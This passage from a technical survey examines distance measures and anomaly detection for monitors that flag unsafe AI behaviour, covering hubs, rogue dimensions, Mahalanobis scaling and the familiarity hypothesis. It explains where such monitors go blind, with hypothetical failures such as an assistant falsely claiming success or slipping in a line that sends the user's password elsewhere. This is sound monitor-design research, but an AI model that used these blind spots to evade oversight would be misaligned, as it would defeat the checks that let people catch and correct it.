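Lookups usually include normalisation, which already partly corrects for hubs. As the table shows, it removed more than half of the hubs for Pythia and Llama but almost none for Opt and Olmo.

Another simple step is centring, which means subtracting the average vector $m$ from every representation before normalising. Centring doesn't affect straight-line distances between the original vectors, because it moves all points together, but it does change similarities based on inner products. The average inner product of a stored example $x$ with the queries is $x \cdot m$, so examples that point in the same direction as $m$ have a high average similarity to the queries. After centring, this average inner product is zero for every stored example. Some hubs can still remain because of normalising and differences in density.

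Local scaling changes the distances themselves. Let $\mu_i$ be the average distance from point $i$ to its $K$ nearest neighbours, and $\bar\mu$ the average of all the $\mu_i$. The version that Salvy and colleagues build on replaces the distance $d_{ij}$ with

$$d'_{ij} = d_{ij}\,\frac{\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\mu_i\,\mu_j}} .$$

A point in a dense region has a small $\mu$, so the adjustment increases its distances to other points. Suppose a query is 9 units from a hub with $\mu = 6$ and 10 units from another example with $\mu = 10$. The query's own $\mu$ and the constant $\bar\mu$ scale both distances by the same factor, so the comparison is between $9/\sqrt 6 \approx 3.7$ and $10/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The other example is now nearer. Repeating the adjustment until all the $\mu_i$ are nearly equal reduced hubs more than any other method on all 17 combinations of dataset and encoder tested.

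The full method, GICDM, adds a way to handle new points. It cut the number of neighbourhoods containing the worst bedroom hub from 64 to 4, and the four that remained were, on average, more similar to the hub than the original 64. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it raised the correlation between an automatic realism score and human judgements from 0.67 to 0.82 with DINOv3. These gains are in judging generated images, and they do not establish how much the correction would improve the detection of unsafe behaviour.

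Local scaling, applied carelessly, would make a store of safe examples useless for detecting novel failures. The monitor needs a scale for each new case before it can compare that case with a threshold, and the obvious choice is to compute the scale from the distances to the nearest stored examples. But a novel failure far from every stored example has a large average distance, so the formula shrinks its distances until it looks ordinary. Salvy and colleagues encounter this problem with unrealistic images and add a filter that rejects a new point if its scale differs too much from the scales of its neighbours. They set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the same discrepancy among real images and apply it at two neighbourhood sizes. A monitor with these settings would flag roughly 5% to 10% of ordinary cases, far more than the 1% that designers of safety monitors usually aim for.

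## How the choice of distance measure changes the neighbours

Which stored example is nearest depends on the distance formula as well as the vectors, so two monitors with the same stored examples can raise alarms on different conversations. Most designs use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Both can give misleading results on a language model's raw activations, where a few coordinates may be far larger than the rest. Other measures correct for this, but each makes some other kind of failure harder to detect.

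### The measures

Several common distances between two vectors $x$ and $y$ of $d$ numbers come from one formula:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=2$ gives the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. Setting $p=1$ gives the L1 or Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences. Values of $p$ below 1 give the fractional norms, which are not true distances because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. With $p=0.5$, the point $(1,1)$ is 4 away from $(0,0)$, but the route through $(1,0)$ has length 2.

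The formula for cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\lVert x\rVert_2\,\lVert y\rVert_2}.$$

A rank-based measure first replaces each number by its position $R$ when the vector's own coordinates are sorted by size. It then compares the two sets of positions, usually with Spearman's rank correlation (this form assumes no ties):

$$\rho(x,y)=1-\frac{6\sum_i\big(R(x_i)-R(y_i)\big)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

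The Mahalanobis distance needs reference data as well as the new vector. If $\mu$ is the average of that data and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together, then

$$D_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

For uncorrelated coordinates, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ simply divides each squared deviation by that coordinate's variance.

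Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are closely related, since

$$\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2=\lVert x\rVert_2^2+\lVert y\rVert_2^2-2\,\lVert x\rVert_2\lVert y\rVert_2\cos(x,y).$$

When all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between $x$ and $y$ is $2-2\cos(x,y)$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the neighbours identically. If lengths differ, the order can change. For the query $(1,0)$, the point $(3,0)$ ranks above $(0.8,0.6)$ under cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as the query, but below it under Euclidean distance because it is 2 away instead of 0.63.

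### Rogue dimensions

The vectors $(100,1,0)$ and $(100,0,1)$ have a cosine of $10{,}000/10{,}001\approx0.9999$, although their last two coordinates, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, have a cosine of 0 on their own. The first coordinate is so large that the difference in the other two barely affects the result.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that language models produce vectors much like these. Earlier work had shown that the models' representations are anisotropic, meaning that they crowd into a narrow range of directions, so even randomly chosen words have a high cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term per coordinate and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, models from 2018 and 2019 with 768 numbers per vector. A few coordinates, which they named rogue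 dimensions, accounted for most of the similarity in the later layers. In XLNet's eleventh layer, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A nearest-neighbour lookup can still work when the average cosine is high. If the first coordinate were 100 in every vector, all cosines would be close to 1, but their order would still depend on the other coordinates, and a threshold calibrated on the same vectors would allow for the narrow range. The other coordinates have little effect on the order when the large coordinate also varies a lot. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. In BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained only 4.6%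 of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed, but 23% with three removed.

Setting dimensions to zero one at a time also showed that the rogue dimensions were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. They correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so a lookup on vectors that contain them might match conversations by length or punctuation instead of content.

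The next table shows how a large, varying coordinate affects several measures. The query is $(100,1,0)$. One stored example, $(100,0,1)$, matches the query only in the large coordinate, and the other, $(10,1,0)$, matches it only in the two small ones. Canberra distance divides the difference in each coordinate by the sum of the two absolute values, then adds the results (0/0 counts as 0).

| Measure | Query and (100, 0, 1) | Query and (10, 1, 0) | Nearer example |
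|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 90 | (100, 0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9999 | 0.996 | (100, 0, 1) |
| L1 distance | 2 | 90 | (100, 0, 1) |
| Fractional norm, p = 0.5 | 4 | 90 | (100, 0, 1) |
| Canberra distance | 2 | 0.82 | (10, 1, 0) |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 1 | (10, 1, 0) |

The second example is nearest under Canberra distance and rank correlation because both limit how much any one coordinate can contribute. Whether it is the better neighbour depends on what the first coordinate encodes. If a failure appeared as a drop from 100 to 10 in that coordinate, rank correlation would not detect it.

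Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the later layers no longer looked worse than the earlier ones.

Anisotropy also occurs in models beyond these four, including some that don't process text. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured it in models that read single characters, speech models and image models. In the speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. They attribute anisotropy to self-attention, which transformers use to weigh one token against another. During training, the vectors that self-attention compares drift in a shared direction, which lets the model focus sharply on particular tokens. "Inherent" may be too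 strong, because one of the transformer image models they tested showed no anisotropy.

### L1 and fractional norms

Interest in alternatives to Euclidean distance goes back to Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*. For two points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates, they proved that relative contrast, measured from the origin, behaves for large $d$ like

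$$\frac{C}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2p+1}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Lower values of $p$ give more contrast. L1 distance has about 29% more than Euclidean distance, and $p=0.5$ has about 58% more. But the factor $1/\sqrt d$ is the same for every $p$, so a lower $p$ delays distance concentration without preventing it.

Aggarwal and colleagues also counted how many nearest neighbours shared the query's label in five public datasets. On a dataset describing molecules, they found 405 matches with Euclidean distance, 683 with L1 and 893 with $p=0.5$, compared with 140 for random picks. On a breast cancer dataset, the counts for the same three measures differed little, at 5,052, 5,196 and 5,268.

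A larger test did not confirm the advantage. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, compared the measures on 37 two-way classification problems, using the 11 nearest neighbours. Lower $p$ gave more contrast between near and far points, but performance did not differ statistically significantly between $p=2$, $1$ and $0.5$, so more contrast does not necessarily mean that the nearest points are the right ones.

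A more specific use of lower values of $p$ is to reduce the influence of rogue dimensions. Suppose two vectors differ by 10 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of 100 others. The coordinate with the large difference contributes half of the sum inside the Euclidean formula, 9% of the L1 sum and 3% of the sum for $p=0.5$. The benefit should therefore depend on whether the representation has rogue dimensions.

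### Cosine against rank-based measures

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, June 2026) supports this. It compared 19 measures on 19 models that turn text into vectors, with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. Ten were encoders trained to place similar texts close together, such as BGE and E5. The other nine were ordinary language models, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with the average or last token vector representing the text. The test data were seven datasets of sentence pairs, labelled for how similar the two sentences are, whether they are paraphrases, or whether one follows from the other. Each measure's score was the rank correlation between its similarities and these labels.

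Parupudi called a model crowded if one coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. Nine models were crowded and ten were well spread. Cosine similarity scored 0.324 on average for the crowded models and 0.602 for the others. The table shows the average gain or loss from replacing cosine similarity with another measure.

| Measure | Nine crowded models | Ten well-spread models |
|---|---|---|
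| Rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Fractional norm, p = 0.5 | +0.034 | −0.001 |
| L1 distance | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Largest single difference | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Inner product without normalising | −0.152 | −0.019 |

For well-spread models, no alternative was usefully better than cosine. For crowded models, measures that limit the influence of single coordinates did better than cosine, and the gain grew with the share of variance in the top coordinate (a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 models). GPT-2 had 41% of its variance in one coordinate and gained 0.148 from the best alternative.

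Whether alternatives to cosine helped depended more on how a model's vectors were spread than on how it was trained. They helped for E5-Mistral, an encoder trained for cosine similarity whose vectors are crowded, but not for multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model whose vectors are well spread. A high average cosine between random pairs did not reliably indicate that cosine would work poorly. For multilingual-E5-large, that average was 0.71, but the top coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine worked well.

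To test whether the dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance. Cosine similarity's score on the crowded models rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over it shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. On the well-spread models, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

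The result is relevant to any monitor that runs on raw activations, but the seven tasks tested general similarity of meaning in short, mostly English texts. None of them involved unsafe behaviour, so the gains do not carry over directly to a store of safe or unsafe conversations. Even after switching measures, the crowded models still performed worse than the well-spread ones.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

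A more basic problem is that the cosine between two embeddings can change without changing the model's predictions, as *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows for simple recommendation models. These models give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. For example, two items at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0, but dividing their second coordinates by 10 raises it to 0.98.

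Both versions score equally well under one common training objective, so the cosines depend on which one training happens to produce. In an extreme case, one allowed scaling makes the similarity between any two different items exactly zero. A second objective, which penalises large values in the user and item vectors separately, fixes the scaling. Steck and colleagues point out that this makes the cosines unique but not necessarily meaningful.

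Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks. A similar rescaling is possible in the last layer of a language model. Multiplying one coordinate of the final vector by 10 and dividing the matching output weights by 10 leaves every predicted probability the same but changes the similarities between stored conversations.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the training objective, rather than cosine similarity, causes the ambiguity, which disappears if training keeps the vectors at length 1. This defence applies better to text encoders trained on cosine similarity than to raw activations. Normalising activations afterwards, as a lookup does, doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions.

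### What Mahalanobis scaling repairs and assumes

The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it measures deviations relative to the spread of the data. If a coordinate is ten times larger, so is its standard deviation, and the two cancel. This also stops a rogue dimension from dominating merely because of its size, and it lets directions in which the data vary little affect the distance. Suppose safe data have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A new case 10 units from the average along the first direction is only one standard deviation away, which is ordinary. A case 1 unit from the average along the second is ten standard deviations away, although its Euclidean distance from the average is a tenth as large.

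Ganguly and colleagues illustrate the difference between Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, scoring each by its distance from the centre of the safe ones. The AUROC was 0.733 with Euclidean distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance. They also suggest that simple distances work well on modern language-model embeddings because those embeddings spread out evenly. But if the safe texts varied equally in all directions, the two distances would rank every case identically, so a real gap in AUROC implies that they vary unevenly.

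However, part of such a gap can be an artefact. If a covariance matrix is estimated from 10,000 normally distributed vectors of 1,024 numbers, the length Ganguly and colleagues give for their safe embeddings, new vectors from the same source would have squared Mahalanobis distances about 11% higher, on average, than the vectors used for the estimate. That difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.96 between two sets of equally safe texts. The 0.944 would therefore be inflated if the same safe texts were used for both estimating and scoring.

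Estimating the covariance also takes a lot of data. For 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and computing its inverse requires at least 4,097 examples. A safe store usually has that many, but a failure store often does not. The designer of a failure store could still use the covariance of safe data to scale the differences between a new case and each recorded failure.

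The other assumption is that the reference data form a single cloud around their average, ideally a bell curve. If safe conversations form two groups, at −10 and +10 along some direction, their average is at 0. A novel failure at 0 would then get the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, even though its nearest safe example is 10 units away. The usual remedy is to use the distance to the nearest of several group averages, with one covariance shared by all groups, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sets out. Conversations generally lack the labelled groups that image classifiers come with, so the designer has to decide how to divide them.

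### Nearest neighbours against Mahalanobis on images

In 2022, Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on image classifiers. They argued that the bell-curve assumption was unrealistic, and their vectors failed a statistical test of it. The table shows the percentage of novel images that passed as normal when 95% of normal images passed, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The nearest-neighbour column uses the distance to the 50th neighbour.

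| Novel images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.7 | 18.5 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Textures | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| Places (Places365) | 83.5 | 47.8 |
| Average | 37.9 | 29.2 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was better on average, but Mahalanobis distance missed fewer images in three of the five sets. Nearest-neighbour distance had a clearer advantage on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. With a network trained to group images of the same kind, it missed 38.5% of novel images, while Mahalanobis distance missed 63.2%.

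Nearly all the novel images passed as normal under the nearest-neighbour method unless the vectors were first divided by their length. Normal images had longer vectors than novel ones, which increased the distances between normal images. For example, two normal vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 are 10 units apart, while a novel vector of length 2 with a cosine of 0.2 to one of them is only 9.8 away from it. When all three are scaled to length 1, the distances become 1 and 1.26, so the novel image is farther away.

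Later work found that normalising the vectors also improves the Mahalanobis distance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced the distance's uneven results to variation in vector length, which violates its bell-curve assumption. Normalising first gave consistent improvements across 44 image models, and the normalised version outperformed other recent methods. The 2022 ranking therefore does not settle which approach is better, even for images.

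### Choosing a measure without knowing the failure

The ranking of measures varies because each depends on a different property of the representation. Normalising removes vector length, which helps when length is misleading but hurts detection if length carries the signal. Rank-based measures help when a few coordinates dominate for reasons unrelated to content. Mahalanobis scaling helps when the informative directions are weak and the safe data form one cloud. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that the success of Mahalanobis detection on images depends strongly on the model. The differences between models tracked two properties of the normal data: local intrinsic dimension, and how steeply variance falls from the strongest directions to the weakest.

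A designer can measure such properties on safe data alone, and so rule out measures that clearly do not suit the representation. But safe data cannot reveal which directions a novel failure will affect. Take again the case of 4,096 independent directions, 50 with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.001, and score each new case by its distance from the centre. Even with a perfectly known covariance, the better measure depends on the failure:

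| Failure | AUROC, Euclidean | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 5 standard deviations along a strong direction | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Shift of 20 standard deviations along a weak direction | 0.51 | 0.999 |

Mahalanobis distance detects the shift along a weak direction that Euclidean distance misses. But it gives all 4,096 directions equal influence, so ordinary variation in 4,046 weak directions obscures a moderate shift along a strong one.

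The same trade-off arises between almost any two measures. Suppose both have thresholds that pass 99% of safe cases, but they pass different regions of the space. If safe cases can occur anywhere in the space, neither region can contain the other, because the larger one would then pass more safe cases. Each measure therefore flags some cases that the other passes. A failure that nobody has described could be any of these cases, so no measure is the best choice for detecting it. Running two measures together covers more possibilities, but to keep the combined false positive rate within 1%, the designer would have to lower the rate for each measure, for example to 0.5%, and would then miss some failures that either measure would have caught on its own.

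## Failures that the representation does not set apart

A better distance measure helps only if safe and unsafe cases have different representations. If an encoder maps an honest error report and a false claim of success to the same vector, every stored example is equally far from both. Any monitor that uses only that vector must flag both or neither.

More often the two kinds of case overlap partially, and the amount of overlap limits every monitor. Let $T$ be the largest gap, over all regions of the space, between the share of failures and the share of safe cases that fall in the region (statisticians call this the total variation distance). A monitor with a fixed threshold flags whatever falls in some region, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate $\alpha$ by at most $T$. Applying this at every threshold also limits the AUROC:

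$$R_\alpha \le \alpha + T, \qquad \text{AUROC} \le \tfrac12 + T - \tfrac{T^2}{2}.$$

With $T=0.1$, no monitor can catch more than 11% of failures at a false positive rate of 1%, or reach an AUROC above 0.595. These limits hold for distances, probes and any other function of the representation.

Representations can be close together without overlapping in this sense, and a measure that rescales directions, such as the Mahalanobis distance, may still separate them.

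### What training discards

In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) explains why overlap is likely in image classifiers. Telling $k$ classes apart takes only $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits, which is 4 bits for ten classes and 10 for a thousand. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 24,576 bits. Garrepalli therefore expects a classifier to work by removing information until little more than the class remains. In doing so, it may remove distinctions that never helped with the training task.

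*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. The network labelled 95% of test images correctly. But the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs, which the network had never seen, with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. Dogs probably share the features that separate cats from vehicles, such as fur, and training never rewarded the network for telling the two animals apart. In a plot of the two directions of greatest variance, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats.

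### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

An AUROC as low as 0.537 has two possible causes. The features may be indistinguishable, meaning that the representation does not separate novel inputs from familiar ones. Or the representation may separate them along only a few directions, and that signal is lost when the distance also counts many irrelevant features. The failure to detect a shift of five standard deviations in one of 4,096 coordinates was of the second kind.

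Li and colleagues measured both causes in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, two of them convolutional networks and two of them transformers. The novel images came from three collections: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 kinds), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). The procedure had three steps:

1. Train an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and novel images, and test it on held-out images. An ordinary detector has no access to the novel images. The oracle's shortfall from an AUROC of 1 counts as error from indistinguishable features.
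2. Run PCA on the familiar and novel features together, keep the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gives the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC, and compare the result with the score on all features. The gain counts as error from irrelevant features.
3. Assign whatever error remains to other causes.

For example, if the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.75 on all features and 0.87 on the chosen directions, and the oracle scored 0.92, then the total error of 0.25 would consist of 0.08 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.05 from other causes.

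On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from novel images. Choosing the directions with knowledge of the novel images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, that gain closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

However, the chosen directions did not transfer. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions computed with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but clearly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. A designer who tunes a safe store on one kind of recorded failure could similarly weaken it against others. Methods that try to identify irrelevant directions from familiar data alone gave the transformers little or no improvement.

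A nonlinear method could have a lower error than the linear oracle used by Li and colleagues, so they overstate the case when they call the oracle's error irreducible for any feature-based method. If familiar cases lay on a sphere and novel ones at its centre, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle's score is still a useful estimate, but it does not limit how well distance measures can perform.

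Garrepalli's earlier experiments avoid this problem by using a random forest, a non-linear classifier, as the oracle. They used CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four novel ones, and CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel. The table gives AUROCs for the oracle and two practical scores. The local outlier factor divides a case's average distance to its nearest neighbours by those neighbours' average distances to their own nearest neighbours. The largest logit is the classifier's highest raw score for any known class, and a low value suggests novelty. One version of each network learned only to classify, and the other also learned to reconstruct the image from its representation.

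| Score | CIFAR-10, classify only | CIFAR-10, classify and reconstruct | CIFAR-100, classify only | CIFAR-100, classify and reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.441 | 0.413 |
| Largest logit | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Oracle | 0.905 | 0.983 | 0.789 | 0.825 |

Reconstruction forced the networks to keep more information, which raised the oracle's scores, but the local outlier factor did not improve. Its AUROC was below 0.5, so it rated novel images as slightly more ordinary than known ones, even where the oracle could separate them almost perfectly.

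Garrepalli also trained networks on the novel classes to find out how much a better representation could help. For the classify-only networks, this raised the oracle's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.987 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.789 to 0.809 on CIFAR-100. Most of the oracle's error on CIFAR-100 remained even when the network had seen the novel classes.

### Attempted remedies

Confidence scores such as the largest logit depend on the same features as distances, so they cannot separate cases with identical features. Li and colleagues found that adding a confidence score to the Mahalanobis distance helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.

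Training on examples of novelty worked only when the examples resembled the novel inputs that came later. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then identified bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which were more like the known classes.

Results improved slowly with model size. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to a large version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error for that model was still above 5%, and the best practical method performed much worse than the oracle. Using knowledge of the novel images to select directions recovered much of the difference.

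### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, offer an explanation of which novel inputs a detector catches. They propose that detectors based on the largest logit succeed mainly because familiar features are missing, and that the presence of new features contributes little. The logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum,

$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, z_j ,$$

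where $z_j$ is the strength of the network's response to the $j$-th feature it has learned. Many of these features are patterns typical of the known classes. A novel object has fewer of them, so fewer features respond and the largest logit falls.

The same reasoning predicts that nearest-neighbour similarity will miss a failure that keeps every familiar feature and adds a pattern to which the network has learned no response. Adding the pattern doesn't change any $z_j$, so the logits and the distances to all stored examples stay the same.

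If the representation responds only weakly to a new pattern, detection improves only a little. Suppose a stored safe example lies at $(1,1,1,1,0)$, where the first four coordinates are familiar features and the fifth responds weakly to the new pattern. A case that loses one familiar feature lies at $(1,1,1,0,0)$, and a case that keeps all four and adds the new pattern lies at $(1,1,1,1,0.2)$. After normalising, the case with the missing feature is 0.52 from the stored example, and the case with the new pattern is 0.10 from it. A detector that flags cases more than 0.3 from the nearest safe example would therefore flag the missing feature and pass the new pattern.

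A coding assistant might produce such a failure by completing a task as asked but adding one line that sends the user's password elsewhere. Averaging over tokens would make the line even harder to detect. If the line changes 20 of 2,000 token vectors, the average vector moves by at most a hundredth of the average change in those 20.

Dietterich and Guyer give the example of a picture that contains both a familiar and a novel object. They argue, but do not test, that the familiar object produces a high logit and the novel one therefore goes undetected. This is less certain for a nearest-neighbour lookup, because distance depends on all the coordinates, including those that don't affect the winning class's logit. If the novel object activates features associated with other classes, the combination may be unusual enough to flag.

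*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) describes a related "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently misclassify novel categories as the training categories they closely resemble.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's measurements support the main claim. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features that each image activated above a fixed level. Images of the known classes activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

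A second experiment blurred the main object in each photograph and recorded which features changed, to check that the missing responses came from the object and not the background. In 857 pictures of novel objects, nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit.

They also tested three predictions. The first was that the largest logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because it weights features by their relevance to each class, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses one weighting for all classes. The largest logit did better on all five benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.883, compared with 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since irrelevant features or differences in vector length could also explain the gap.

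Second, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from novel ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. A safe conversation that breaks off halfway might cause a false alarm for the same reason.

Third, training on additional classes should produce more informative features. In a test with ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC of the largest logit from 0.757 to 0.886, but that of the Mahalanobis distance only from 0.540 to 0.588. The richer features helped the largest logit, which can select the relevant features for each class, far more than the Mahalanobis distance, which uses them all.

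### Looking for unexplained features

One way to address the blind spot is to check how much of the input the network's response accounts for. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, add such a check to a nearest-neighbour score:

$$A(x) = F(x) + w\,G(x), \qquad G(x) = 1-\cos\big(e(x),\,x\big).$$

Here $F(x)$ is the sum of the distances from $x$ to its two nearest normal examples in the representation, and $w$ balances the two scores. The vector $e(x)$ is the network's explanation of its output, in the same form as the input. This explanation comes from using a B-cos network, whose entire computation for a given input reduces to a single linear transformation. If part of the input contributes nothing to the output, $e(x)$ and $x$ point in different directions and $G(x)$ rises, even when the representation looks ordinary.

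The combined score missed up to 40% fewer anomalies than earlier methods on hard benchmarks. Its average AUROC over eight benchmarks was 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the next best method. The method needs a special kind of network, which was also trained to separate normal images from artificial outliers, so a designer could not simply apply the method to the activations of an existing language model.

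The combined score reached 0.893 on photographs of manufactured items with small defects. An earlier method, PatchCore, reached 0.991 by storing and comparing local features instead of one vector per image, although it did poorly on most of the other benchmarks. Local comparison suits defects that leave the rest of the image unchanged. Dietterich and Guyer similarly suggest finding the objects in a picture and scoring each one separately. The equivalent for a conversation would be to compare each message or passage separately, which would make a single suspicious line easier to detect but create more opportunities for false alarms.

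Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, trace part of the problem to the classifier's last step, where the network computes each logit by multiplying many features by weights near zero. This helps to separate the known classes but suppresses information about whether an input is novel. Their method compares an input with the average for its predicted class, using the features both before and after this multiplication. For one class, the average logit was only slightly higher for known images (8.96) than for novel images that the network mistook for that class (8.14). The averages of their method's combined score were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. They report significant improvements across five ImageNet models.

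These final weights do not affect a lookup on the features themselves, but neither method can recover information that earlier layers have removed.

### From image classifiers to language models

A language model's training rewards preserving more distinctions than an image classifier's does. Predicting the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can draw on up to about 17 bits of information, and the model makes such a prediction at every position. A classifier that only labels a conversation safe or unsafe needs one bit. Pretraining therefore probably gives language models much broader features, but a particular distinction may still be missing from the one vector that a lookup stores.

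The image results suggest that broad pretraining matters most when it has covered the novel material. In a comparison of 54 image models, Li and colleagues found that performance on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply among models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come. These networks had already been trained on the pictures that the detector treated as novel. The same may be true of many AI failures. A language model's pretraining data probably includes descriptions of fraud and sabotage, even if the monitor's designer has no recorded example of an assistant committing either.

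Indistinguishable features may thus be a smaller problem in language models than in small image classifiers. But irrelevant features could be a larger problem, because a model that represents many distinctions also has many directions unrelated to any given failure. The reconstruction and extra-class experiments both suggest this, since richer features helped the distance-based scores little or not at all. Sivaprasad and Fritz also cite theoretical and experimental work in which making features more expressive eventually stopped improving anomaly detection.

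Li and colleagues' one test on text is of limited help here. They used BART, a language model another developer had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted at least 95% of pairs based on image captions. But the scores measured confidence rather than distance, and the caption pairs posed the same task in a different genre, so accepting them was not necessarily a mistake.

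A designer can apply the oracle test to a language model by leaving one kind of recorded failure out of the monitor's examples, training a probe on some cases of that kind along with safe cases, and comparing the probe with the lookup on the remaining cases. If only the probe does well, the representation contains the distinction but the distance does not reflect it. If both do poorly, another layer or encoder may be needed. The result applies only to that kind of failure, because the probe needs examples of it to train on.

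### Choice of layer and fine-tuning

Each layer of a language model computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so the vectors for all tokens together cannot gain information about the input from one layer to the next. But a single token's vector can gain information from other tokens through self-attention. The last token's vector may therefore hold little information about the conversation in an early layer and more in a middle layer. Later layers specialise in next-token prediction, which led Skean and colleagues to favour a layer before the last.

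A layer with more information is not necessarily better for nearest-neighbour lookup. One of Garrepalli's networks learned to place images of the same class close together on a sphere of radius 1. An oracle trained to recognise both novelty and each known class had an AUROC of 0.775 on this network's final layer and 0.818 on the layer before it. With the same change of layer, the AUROC of the local outlier factor fell from 0.660 to 0.462.

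The best layer may also depend on the failure. Sivaprasad and Fritz measured unexplained features at the input for small visual defects, at layer 6 for clearly different objects, and near the output for objects similar to the normal ones. They chose these layers by type of anomaly, which a designer cannot do for a failure nobody has described. Comparing several layers at once increases false positives in the same way as running several distance measures.

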